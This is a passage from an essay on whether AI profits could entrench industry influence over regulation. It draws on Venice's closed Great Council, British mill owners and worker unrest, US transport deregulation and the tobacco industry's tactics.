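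The same tools also help the industry's opponents. The reviewers' union could never afford to hire someone to read every insurance bill in 50 states, but it can afford an AI system that does. If the cost of expertise has been the main barrier to lobbying, AI could narrow the gap between the two sides.

Officials' attention is harder to expand. *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (Charles, 2026) reports that lawyers in Congress are already struggling to review a flood of error-prone bills drafted with AI. When everyone can send a well-argued memo, each memo has less influence and personal connections to decision-makers may matter more, which would favour established lobbies. Unequal access to the technology would also favour them. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices may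 use chatbots but not the more advanced systems they are trying to regulate. Companies that lobby those offices face no such restriction.

Legislators' own AI systems might also pass on the influence of money. A staff member for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democrats' nominee for speaker, built a program that went through more than 114,000 social media posts and drafted political advice. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) relays a report about a memo the program produced in September, after a former Anthropic researcher had publicly warned about AI. The memo recommended "hearings/oversight" of the technology "rather than a bill" and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats.

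Jeffries's office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so the memo probably changed nothing. A human strategist might have given the same advice, but strategists work for only a few politicians at a time. Hundreds of offices could use the same AI model and get similar advice about which donors to avoid offending.

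## Venetian merchants and British mill owners

In medieval Venice, the richest merchants closed politics and the best trade routes to newcomers, and their families kept power for nearly five centuries. In Britain, the owners of textile machines won the freedom to replace skilled workers, but workers later won legal unions, shorter hours and the vote. The British case is the closest precedent for AI profits funding rules that favour automation, because the mill owners' profits came from labour-saving machines. Venice had little or no automation, but its records show unusually clearly how a rich group can entrench its advantage.

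### How trade opened up Venice

Venetians nominally elected their ruler, the doge, but *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) shows that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge, and that most came from three dynasties. Trade with the eastern Mediterranean made many more families rich. Important Venetians endorsed the doge's documents, and the number of endorsers on surviving documents rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. More than half came from families that no earlier Venetian document mentions.

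These new merchants wanted a say in government. In 1032 a silk merchant who had led a revolt became doge, and from then on doges could not appoint their successors. In 1172 a mob killed the doge after a disastrous naval expedition, and leading merchants set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. Twenty years later the doge could do almost nothing without a council's approval. At this stage the new profits limited the doge's power because so many people shared them.

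A contract called the colleganza let poorer men share in the profits of Venice's overseas trade. An investor who stayed in Venice put up the money, and a travelling merchant took it abroad, traded with it and brought back the proceeds. The investor usually took three-quarters of the profit and the merchant a quarter. The investor bore any loss, up to the original stake.

In 1199 Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, took 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Constantinople on these terms. A good voyage could double the money. The investor would then get back the 300 pounds plus 225 of the profit, and Stagnario would earn the other 75 without risking any money of his own. By 1207 he held public office in Constantinople and was financing other men's voyages.

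### How the richest merchants closed it

This mobility threatened the established families. Puga and Trefler identified the families of 8,178 names on the Great Council's membership lists from 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Even the Faliers, who had produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

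After four failed attempts, the established families restricted entry to the Great Council in February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the council during the previous four years could keep his seat with the support of only 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council, which the old families controlled. Newcomers faced much higher barriers. By 1323 a man could join only if his father and grandfather had been members. The share of families dropping out of the Great Council each year fell from about 1.2% before the closure to 0.14% afterwards.

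Opponents tried to force their way into the council chamber in 1300, and an armed rising in 1310 nearly succeeded. Some historians blame personal grudges or clan rivalry more than the closure. The council responded to the rising by creating the Council of Ten, a secretive security body that soon had its own police. It had also been buying off its most dangerous critics with seats. Of the 257 families in the Great Council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure.

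The nobles then took over the trade in the most valuable goods, such as silk and spices. Galleys carried these goods, and most galleys had been privately owned. In the 1320s the state began to supply the galleys and let only nobles bid for the right to operate them. A law of 1324 also stopped merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which kept out the poor men whom the colleganza had helped.

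Puga and Trefler use a model to explain why the political closure came first. In it, making council seats hereditary harms only the middling merchants who might have earned one. Suppose each council member, with the state's forces behind him, can match four opponents in a fight. If members are 10% of the population and middling merchants 45%, a revolt succeeds, because the members can match only 40%. Once members reach 12%, they can match 48% and can safely close the council.

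Restricting trade harms everyone outside the council (88% of the population in this example), so the same members would now lose by 48 to 88. They need to be 20% of the population to match their opponents (80 against 80), so they let in rich outsiders before restricting trade. The percentages are invented, but the real council grew from about 415 members to about 950.

Puga and Trefler examined 381 surviving colleganza contracts to find out whether the trade restrictions worked. Commoners, meaning people with no relatives in the council, took part in 51% of the contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342. All 34 of these later contracts came from a single notary, which weakens this evidence. Commoners had appeared in only seven of his 44 contracts in the years just before 1324, so their share of his contracts fell from 16% to 3%. Commoners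 also kept trading in cheaper bulk goods.

The later records are more persuasive. Between 1495 and 1529, twelve families held about half the shares in the galley trade. In 1500, three brothers from the Marcello family owned every share in two of a convoy's three galleys. A few years later, a son-in-law of one of the brothers told his son to collude with the other galley operators to force down the price of wool in Valencia and then push it up in Venice. Puga and Trefler also used 6,959 noble marriages to show that the families at the centre of Venetian society in the 1400s were mostly those that had held the most council seats before 1297.

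They conclude that trade caused both the opening and the closure of Venice's political system, because it first enriched many people and then made a few rich enough to shut out the rest. The timing fits this explanation well, but evidence from one city can't rule out other causes.

The excluded Venetians never overturned the arrangement. It became less valuable as trade moved elsewhere, and by the mid-1500s manufacturing had overtaken shipping as the city's main source of growth. In the 1640s, when the republic needed money for a war over Crete, it began selling noble rank to rich families for about 100,000 ducats each. The arrangement ended under foreign threat in May 1797, when Napoleon's army was at the edge of the lagoon and the Great Council voted to abolish itself.

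### The old cloth laws

English woollen workers in 1800 had legal protections that most workers facing AI lack. A Tudor statute banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of the cloth so it could be trimmed smooth. Another limited the number of looms in one building, and a third, from 1563, required a seven-year apprenticeship. According to Calderdale Council, workers believed these laws protected their jobs, while factory masters called them archaic.

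The masters had a point. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, explains that a person could learn to weave in two or three years, so many of the best weavers had never served a full apprenticeship. An employer who obeyed the law would have had to dismiss good workers and hire others who were no better.

Employers asked Parliament to suspend or repeal the laws, and at first they failed. According to a petition from Gloucestershire weavers recorded in Hansard, the official report of parliamentary debates, the employers obtained a bill suspending the laws for a year near the end of the session in July 1803. The weavers did not oppose it because, as they understood it, the employers had solemnly promised to bring in a full revision early in the next session. Instead, each year the employers waited until the session was nearly over, told Parliament that it had no time to investigate,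 and asked for another suspension. The weavers complained that the employers meanwhile broke the laws daily and were "making fortunes to themselves".

This is the weavers' account, but the parliamentary debates partly support it. In March 1806 an MP told the House that cloth workers from Yorkshire and Lancashire had petitioned three years in a row. Lord Temple, speaking for the government, replied that ministers meant to continue the suspension while they prepared new rules. As long as Parliament kept postponing the argument about the old laws, the employers didn't need to win it.

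A committee of MPs then settled the argument in the employers' favour. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) credited machinery with much of Britain's success in exporting and called it a man's birthright to use his capital as he liked. It praised the small clothiers who worked at home with their families and a few employees, but dismissed as "wholly without foundation" their fear that factories would wipe them out.

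The committee had figures to support this. Yorkshire produced about 466,000 pieces of woollen cloth in 1805, and the factories it investigated made no more than 8,000 of them, less than 2%. Output from the small clothiers had also grown enormously since 1792. These figures were correct, but the forecast was wrong, and factories dominated the trade within a few decades. The committee had measured how much cloth the factories made, which was little guide to how fast they could grow once the law allowed it. The committee also said that even if the danger were real, Parliament should not necessarily act against it.

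Parliament repealed the old woollen laws in 1809, abolished magistrates' power to set wages in 1813, and ended compulsory apprenticeship in other trades in 1814.

In this case the owners of labour-saving machines asked for a change in the law, got it, and used it to mechanise further. But they may not have captured Parliament in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Most MPs were landowners, and Leeds and Manchester had no MPs of their own. Many politicians sincerely believed in free markets, and wartime governments wanted the revenue from exports. The employers may have won mainly because Parliament already wanted to make the change they asked for.

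### Soldiers and the gallows

Workers had fewer ways to respond. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to demand higher pay or shorter hours, and magistrates could send offenders to prison without a jury trial. The 1800 Act also banned agreements among employers to cut wages, but the authorities hardly ever enforced that part.

In 1811 stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began to smash machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. According to The Victorian Web, the damage came to about a thousand machines in the year to February 1812, at a cost of £6,000 to £10,000. Luddites also petitioned, held public protests and wrote to officials, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*. The knitters were angry about employers who used knitting frames for shoddy, underpaid work. Few Luddites objected to machinery as such, and the knitters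 had used frames themselves for generations.

In Yorkshire the grievance was closer to today's fear of automation. The croppers, highly paid men who trimmed woollen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that could replace them. They had spent years asking Parliament to enforce the old laws, but Parliament repealed them less than three years before the attacks. Losing that legal protection probably made violence more attractive, though war had also damaged trade and food was very expensive.

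The government sent thousands of troops. The UK Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act* of March 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death, on the grounds that earlier penalties had not worked. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, but few peers agreed with him (History of Information, *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech*). In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, three for murdering a mill owner and the rest for crimes such as attacking a mill or stealing during the disturbances.

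### Threshing machines, riots and the vote

The largest wave of unrest came from farm workers. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much grain. From August 1830, labourers burned barns, demanded money and destroyed threshing machines across much of England in what became known as the Swing riots.

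Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They searched old newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soils had more machines and more riots in 1830, but not more unrest before then. By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simpler comparison.

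A figure of 6.5 riots per machine is hard to believe, and missing records probably explain much of it. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement mentioning one. If only about one machine in nine left a record, the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still strong. The effect also seems to have been about a third as large near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work.

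The rioters did not get what they wanted. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them. But the riots may have helped change who could vote.

In 1831 the Whig government wanted a limited extension of the vote, which the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the elections held before and after the main wave. On average, supporters of reform held 43% of a constituency's seats after the 1830 election and 57% after the 1831 election. The increase was larger in constituencies with more riots nearby. Aidt and Franck's lowest estimate attributes about half of the national increase to the riots, and their higher ones attribute all of it.

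To check that the riots hadn't broken out mainly in places that already favoured reform, they used each constituency's travelling time from the village in Kent where the riots began. The riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. They argue that voters who had seen the violence feared a revolution and hoped a modest reform would prevent one.

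In a later paper, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied how MPs voted on the reform bill in March 1831, when it passed by 302 to 301. Peaceful campaigning, popular support and MPs' own political advantage all influenced the vote. Violence in towns had some influence too, but rural violence had none. This is compatible with the 2015 result, since rural riots could frighten local voters without moving the MPs already in Westminster. In the 2015 paper, Aidt and Franck also note that the election was one of five hurdles the bill had to clear, and they think reform would still have come without the riots, but later.

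Riots by labourers angry at machines helped to bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The rioters gained nothing from the Act. The new seats went partly to industrial cities, and many of the new voters were shopkeepers and manufacturers, including some who owned the machines.

### What workers won back

Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. The tailor Francis Place, one of the main campaigners for repeal, expected unions to fade away once they were legal. A wave of strikes followed, and in 1825 Parliament restored many of the restrictions, though it still let workers bargain over pay and hours. The right to organise then grew slowly. Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* lists a law of 1859 that permitted peaceful picketing and one of 1871 that gave unions legal recognition.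 Another law in 1871 made most picketing a crime again. In 1875 Parliament reversed that law and stopped treating workers who broke their contracts as criminals.

Limits on hours came sooner. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, restricted the hours of older children, and provided for inspectors to enforce the rules. The 1847 Act limited women and teenagers in textile mills to a ten-hour day. Men often benefited too, because a mill could not easily run without the women and teenagers.

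Not all mill owners resisted limits on working hours. John Fielden, who steered the 1847 Act through the Commons, owned one of the largest cotton firms in the country. Many landowners also supported the limits, some out of religious conviction and some because manufacturers had just helped to abolish the tariffs that kept grain prices high. The children in the mills had neither votes nor unions, so their bargaining power can't explain why Parliament protected them first.

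| Rule | What employers gained | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on looms and cloth machinery | Suspension in 1803, repeal in 1809 | Parliament never restored them |
| Seven-year apprenticeships | Suspension in the woollen trade in 1803, repeal in other trades in 1814 | Parliament never restored them |
| Restrictions on unions | Bans in 1799 and 1800 | Repeal in 1824, new limits in 1825, broad legal protection by 1875 |
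| Hours in textile mills | Almost no enforceable limits before 1833 | Limits for children in 1833 and for women and teenagers in 1847 |
| The vote | An electorate with almost no labourers | Extensions in 1832, 1867 (many urban workers) and 1884 (many rural workers) |

British workers regained the right to organise about 75 years after losing it, but they never regained the power to stop an employer from buying a machine.

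### The workers whom industry still needed

British factories replaced particular skills while hiring huge numbers of people. Power looms needed people to tend them, and the mills also created work for mechanics, miners, clerks and railway workers. Strikes could still stop production, so employers and politicians had reason to negotiate. Workers would lose that leverage if AI could also do the new jobs, which is the main reason to doubt that the British recovery would repeat itself.

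The handloom weavers are a closer match for workers who are no longer needed. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) describes how they first gained from automation, because spinning machines made their yarn cheaper, and then lost their livelihoods to the power loom. Their numbers fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 50,000 by 1850. They petitioned repeatedly for a minimum wage, but Parliament refused in 1808 and 1835. Later laws on unions and working hours either came too late to help them or covered only factory workers.

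Even in a country where workers as a whole gained power, the weavers whom machines had made unnecessary got almost nothing. But they were scattered across thousands of cottages, so they would have been hard to organise even if employers had needed them.

### The case for letting employers mechanise

The opposing view is that Parliament was right to repeal the Tudor laws in 1809. If it had enforced them, cloth would have stayed expensive, foreign competitors could have taken Britain's export markets, and the jobs might have disappeared anyway. Cheap cotton also let poor families buy clothes that they could wash and replace. Their great-grandchildren were far richer than any cropper, and almost nobody today would choose to live in an economy that had kept the limit on looms.

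Blocking machines may also have done lasting harm. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that places hit by the Swing riots adopted new technology more slowly and produced fewer patents for decades. The published article omits this, so that finding deserves less weight than the rest of the study.

The weakness of this view is that the gains took decades to arrive. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, note that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machinery would help workers, but he changed his mind, probably because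 of what he saw in textiles.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for people or enough extra hiring elsewhere, and that wages are unlikely to rise if workers can't push for a share of the gains. After 1840, Britain had new jobs, and its workers increasingly had unions and the vote. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the improvement. If it came mostly from the new jobs, the political reforms mattered less than this history suggests.

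Voth told the American Economic Association that societies should adopt productive technology and make sure the losers share in the gains. Parliament could have done both by allowing the machines and taxing the mills to pay pensions to displaced croppers and weavers. Instead, it made poor relief harsher in 1834.

By the late 1800s, working men were a large part of the British electorate and could have campaigned to bring back the old limits on mechanisation. Few wanted to, because many now worked with the machines, and their unions fought instead over pay, hours and who would operate them. The fact that mill owners remained free to mechanise is therefore not in itself evidence of lock-in. Venetian commoners had no such choice after 1323. They could not vote in the Great Council or bid for a galley, and they could not safely organise against the families that could.

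## American railways, airlines and tobacco

The Venetian nobles kept their privileges until a foreign army arrived. American transport and tobacco companies also had favourable rules for decades, but they lost most of them in peacetime, through ordinary laws and lawsuits. Workers' bargaining power had little to do with these losses, and in transport the main unions sided with the companies.

### The first federal regulator

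In the 1880s many western farmers could send grain to market on only one railway, which used its monopoly to charge them high rates. Railways also gave free travel passes to politicians, newspaper editors and church ministers to soften opposition. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first independent federal regulator, to supervise the railways.

Historians still disagree about whom the law was meant to help. University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* lists farm groups, merchants and some railway managers among its supporters. The managers had a motive because competing railways kept cutting prices, and their private agreements to stop kept collapsing. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that railway owners wanted the government to end this competition, and that they used popular anger at monopolies to achieve this. *Reconsidering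 Gabriel Kolko* (2013) finds weaknesses in his evidence. His account is also hard to reconcile with the law's ban on "pools", in which competing railways shared out traffic or income.

Another clause generally stopped a railway from charging more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. This could have helped both small towns and the railways. Suppose a railway charged $10 to carry a load to New York from Chicago, where it had competitors, and $15 from a small town on the way, where it had none. It now had to lower the $15 price or raise the $10 one. The town would gain from a lower price, and the railways would gain if they all raised the Chicago price, because that route carried more freight.

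Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989) conclude in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* that the law creating the ICC had to satisfy different interests in the two chambers of Congress, so the ICC began neither purely as a railway cartel nor purely as a remedy for railway abuses. In *The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, they reach a similar conclusion from railway share prices.

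The new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised a railway president that it could be useful because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". His advice suggests capture, but in 1906 Congress gave the ICC real power over the railways by letting it set maximum prices, which protect customers. The case for capture is stronger after 1920, when Congress also let it set minimum prices, which protect companies from being undercut by competitors.

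### Protection from lorries

By the 1930s lorries were taking the railways' most valuable freight. In 1935 Congress extended the ICC's authority to lorries that crossed state lines, with support from the railways and many of the larger lorry firms. Firms already in business could keep their routes. A newcomer had to show that the public needed its service, and existing firms could object that they could carry the goods themselves. Permits often specified both routes and goods, so a lorry might deliver one product to a city and have to drive home empty. Lorry firms also set prices jointly, and in 1948 Congress exempted this practice from antitrust law.

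Unprocessed farm produce was exempt from these rules, and in the 1950s the courts ruled that the exemption covered ready-to-cook poultry. The Department of Agriculture found that the price of moving poultry by lorry then fell by about a third.

The ICC also delayed cheaper methods. In 1961 the Southern Railway built much larger grain wagons and proposed to cut its prices by around 60%. Competing carriers objected, and the railway spent about four years in hearings and courts before it could keep the lower prices. Rules that protect an industry can therefore slow its technology, whereas the loop depends on rules that favour further automation.

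Protection didn't save the railways. The ICC kept rail prices low for bulk goods such as coal and high for manufactured goods, so lorries ended up carrying the manufactured goods. Railways carried about three-quarters of freight between cities in the 1920s and little more than a third by the late 1970s. In 1970 the Penn Central railway went bankrupt, in what was then the largest corporate failure in American history.

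By 1980 many railways wanted freedom to set prices more than they wanted protection, and Congress gave them much of it in the Staggers Act. The lorry firms wanted to stay regulated. Together with the Teamsters union, they fought the Motor Carrier Act of the same year, which let new firms into the industry, and lost. The number of licensed lorry firms more than doubled within a decade. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) at the end of 1995, when it had few powers left.

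### Forty years without a new trunk airline

Airlines asked for regulation in the 1930s, when they were losing money and crashes had frightened passengers. Under a 1938 law, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly each route between states and what they could charge. It protected a group of "trunk" airlines, which flew the main national routes. According to FindLaw, ten of the original 16 remained by 1978 and held 90% of the market. The board had not added any others to the group, although the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* counts 79 applicants since 1950.

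Airlines on the same route charged essentially the same fare, so they competed with better meals and more frequent flights. In *Competition in the Airlines* (1977), Kennedy, Casey and colleagues debated whether this served the public. John Robson, who had just stepped down as the board's chairman, said this competition had wasted the jet engine's large productivity gains on too many flights, while normal fares hardly fell.

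The board had no authority over airlines that did business only within one state, and their fares were much lower. Senator Edward Kennedy pointed out that the 456-mile flight from San Diego to San Francisco cost $32, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $56. Between Dallas and San Antonio, the board's fare was $41 and the intrastate fare was $15 to $25.

Much of the difference came from how many passengers each aircraft carried. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only in California, put 158 seats in a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them. American Airlines put 121 seats in the same aircraft and filled 55%. Pacific Southwest therefore carried about 95 passengers per flight, and American about 67.

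The regulated airlines had some reasonable replies. Albert Casey, who ran American, said the local airlines flew short routes and served no food, though he put the cost of food at only about 2% of a ticket. Edwin Colodny, who ran Allegheny Airlines, said that only 32 routes in the country had more than 1,000 passengers a day, and that profits from busy routes paid for service to smaller places. Kennedy answered that his investigators had checked several airlines' books and found no significant subsidy of this kind. Southwest Airlines, which then flew only in Texas, had also cut fares to the less busy Rio Grande Valley, and traffic there rose from 123,000 passengers in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976.

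The General Accounting Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, made a national estimate in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977). It recalculated the trunk airlines' costs as if they had filled their planes and used them as intensively as less regulated airlines did. On that basis, fares between 1969 and 1974 could have been 18–34% lower. Passengers would have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, in exchange for fuller planes and fewer flights on some routes. GAO presented these totals as a rough guide because they were calculated for a hypothetical industry.

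Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, by 82 votes to 4 in the Senate and 356 to 6 in the House. The act phased out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the start of 1985.

Colodny had warned that a few large airlines would dominate the market, and he had a point. American, Delta and United, the three largest US airlines in 2026, all received certificates as trunk airlines in 1939. In the debate, Casey joked that American would go after Allegheny first. Allegheny grew into US Airways, which merged with American in 2013.

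### Why the protected companies lost

Stigler's reasoning implies that the airlines and lorry firms should have won, because they were well organised and their customers were scattered. In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) set out to explain how a diffuse public interest prevailed instead.

Economists supplied much of the explanation. From the 1960s they compared regulated prices with unregulated ones, and by the mid-1970s those who had studied the question largely agreed that the transport rules raised prices. Politicians rarely get such united advice, and it came with examples anyone could understand, like the $32 flight.

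Kennedy saw an opportunity to use the evidence. He chaired a subcommittee on administrative procedure, so he could investigate the airlines without waiting for the committee that normally dealt with them. *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation* (Kennedy, 1976) describes ten days of hearings with 72 witnesses. Inflation was high, so lower fares were popular. Presidents Ford and Carter both took up deregulation, which let liberals present it as consumer protection and conservatives as smaller government.

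The regulators then acted before Congress did. In April 1976 the CAB, under Robson, supported reducing its own powers. Alfred Kahn, an economist Carter chose to run it in 1977, approved discount fares and opened routes while the bill was still in Congress. The ICC also began to let in many more lorry firms. After that, the companies could no longer protect the old system just by blocking a bill.

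The airlines were also divided. United, the largest, supported deregulation because it expected to do well in an open market. Colodny, who ran Allegheny Airlines, wanted any new law to bar United, American, Delta and Northwest from adding a single route mile for five years. The lorry industry was less divided, and some of its allies went beyond lobbying. In 1982 a jury convicted the Teamsters' president and four other men of conspiring to bribe Howard Cannon, the senator in charge of the lorry deregulation bill, with a chance to buy land in Las Vegas. Prosecutors never charged Cannon, who had helped to pass the bill anyway.

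Derthick and Quirk wrote that by the end of the 1970s, "capture was nowhere in sight". *What caused airline deregulation*, which quotes this line, agrees that capture theory can't explain the reform. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised*, goes further and doubts that the airline rules began as capture. In his account, Congress in 1938 had just watched competition ruin firms during the Depression, honestly believed that airlines needed protection from it, and corrected the mistake once researchers had exposed it. Levine had a stake in this account because he had published an early comparison of California fares in 1965 and later worked for Kahn at the CAB. But it fits the votes better than the view that legislators served the airlines for 40 years and then suddenly stopped.

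A less flattering explanation is that the airlines had little left to defend. They had spent so much on extra flights that the industry had earned the 12% return the board allowed in only one of the previous 25 years, according to an article Robson cited from American's own magazine. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1989 that regulation tends to collapse when it no longer pays. This fits airlines and railways but not lorries, which were deregulated even though firms and drivers had plenty to lose. Lorry permits were still valuable enough in 1980 for firms to trade them, and unionised drivers earned about 50% more than other drivers, a gap that the economist Nancy Rose found fell below 30% after deregulation.

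### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

Cigarette companies mostly wanted the government to leave them alone. Researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, and stronger studies followed in 1950. In December 1953 the heads of the main American companies met in New York with John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded them that paying for science would work better than ignoring it. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 and used it to fund research and publicise sceptics' views.

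The tobacco companies only had to persuade politicians that the dangers of smoking were uncertain, not that smoking was safe. A legislator with tobacco farmers among their constituents could then vote to wait for more research. An executive at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product".

After the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the Federal Trade Commission proposed strong warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress instead passed a 1965 law that required only a mild warning on packets, prevented states from requiring a different one there, and blocked warnings in advertisements for several years. The industry gained this preemption of stronger rules by accepting a weak national one. A later law banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971, but also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health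 grounds. Congress also exempted tobacco from its new laws on consumer products in 1972 and toxic substances in 1976.

The tobacco industry also had a say in government research, for a sensible reason. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco representatives to help plan its search for a less hazardous cigarette because the companies had expertise the institute lacked and would have to make the product.

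Later tactics were more openly obstructive. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy delayed a federal assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. When Massachusetts wanted companies to disclose what was in cigarettes, Philip Morris recruited other businesses to make the opposition look broad and local (*Hiding in the Shadows*). In states that were considering limits on marketing, the industry also ran a programme that was supposed to help parents stop their children smoking. *Harmful Marketing* concludes that the programme's real purpose was to reassure politicians that they didn't need to regulate.

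Tobacco firms also promoted voluntary codes to head off binding rules and keep their access to governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based company, which shows that the firms knew these codes didn't work.

### Leaks, lawsuits and the settlement

Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families brought about 800 lawsuits against tobacco companies. They won only two at trial, and higher courts overturned both verdicts. The companies argued that smokers had chosen to take the risk, and they could outspend anyone who sued.

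In 1994, someone leaked a few thousand secret industry documents to a researcher and campaigner (Smith and McDaniel, 2016, *The Policy Dystopia Model*). The documents showed that the companies had privately accepted much of what they denied in public. In the same month, Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. The argument that smokers had chosen the risk was much weaker here, because the state had made no such choice and was trying to recover its own spending. Other states followed, and private law firms did much of the work in return for a share of any winnings, so the industry no longer had far more money than its opponents.

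Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others in 1996 by settling with several states. In 1997 it admitted that smoking was addictive and handed over documents. In November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards, stop using cartoons in advertisements, and shut the organisations that had spread doubt. They also released millions more documents. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion.

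Congress took longer to act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against it in 2000. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA that authority in 2009. Philip Morris supported the act, and competitors complained that its limits on advertising would preserve the company's market lead. The act also prohibits the FDA from banning cigarettes outright.

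About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998, 21% in 2009 and roughly 11% in 2023. More than half of the decline therefore came before the 1998 settlement, while the industry still had strong influence over Congress and could protect the rules that favoured it. Health warnings, local smoking bans and higher taxes had persuaded many people to stop.

The delay still did enormous harm. The Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans early since 1964. Nobody knows how many would have lived if Congress had acted in 1965, since many would have smoked anyway, but even a twentieth of them would be a million people. Tobacco still kills over 8 million people a year worldwide, and *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) notes that the companies remain profitable.

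The settlement also gave the states a reason to keep the industry in business. In 2003 an Illinois court told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its payments to the states. More than 30 state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond. A government that came to rely on taxes from AI companies could have a similar reason to protect them.

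The industry also still has some influence in Washington. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the Biden administration delayed it and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

### Ending a cartel and imposing a limit

| Industry | How long it kept favourable rules | What ended them | Damage that remained | Still growing when it lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 60 years from 1920, or 93 from 1887 | Bankruptcies, and railways that wanted to set their own prices | Abandoned lines, and a costly federal rescue in the north-east | No, it had lost freight to lorries for decades |
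| Lorries | 45 years, 1935–1980 | Economists' evidence, a willing ICC, Congress | Worthless permits, lower pay for union drivers | Yes |
| Airlines | 40 years, 1938–1978 | Cheap flights within states, Kennedy's hearings, a willing CAB | Decades of high fares, and a market that the old airlines still lead | Yes, traffic grew about 230-fold from 1939 to 1974 |
| Tobacco | 45 years from 1953 to the settlement, or 56 to the 2009 act | Leaked documents, state lawsuits, a company that broke ranks | Millions of early deaths, and states that rely on the payments | No, US cigarette sales had fallen since 1981 |

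Growth did not protect the airlines or the lorry firms, which is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about AI companies. But the transport cases are a poor guide to AI because their rules kept competitors out, whereas AI companies mostly want fewer restrictions.

Ending a cartel is easier than imposing a limit. When Congress opened airline routes to competition, passengers got cheaper tickets, new airlines got customers, and the government had less to do. If a legislature restored human review of insurance claims, it would have to define what counts as a review and pay inspectors to check that reviews took place, and premiums might rise. *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* (Noll, 1996) finds that economists have had more success when they recommended abolishing regulation than when they recommended restructuring it. The airline case would be a closer match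 if AI companies won a licensing requirement that kept out new laboratories. Opponents could then offer the public lower prices from repealing it, though lower prices would probably speed up automation.

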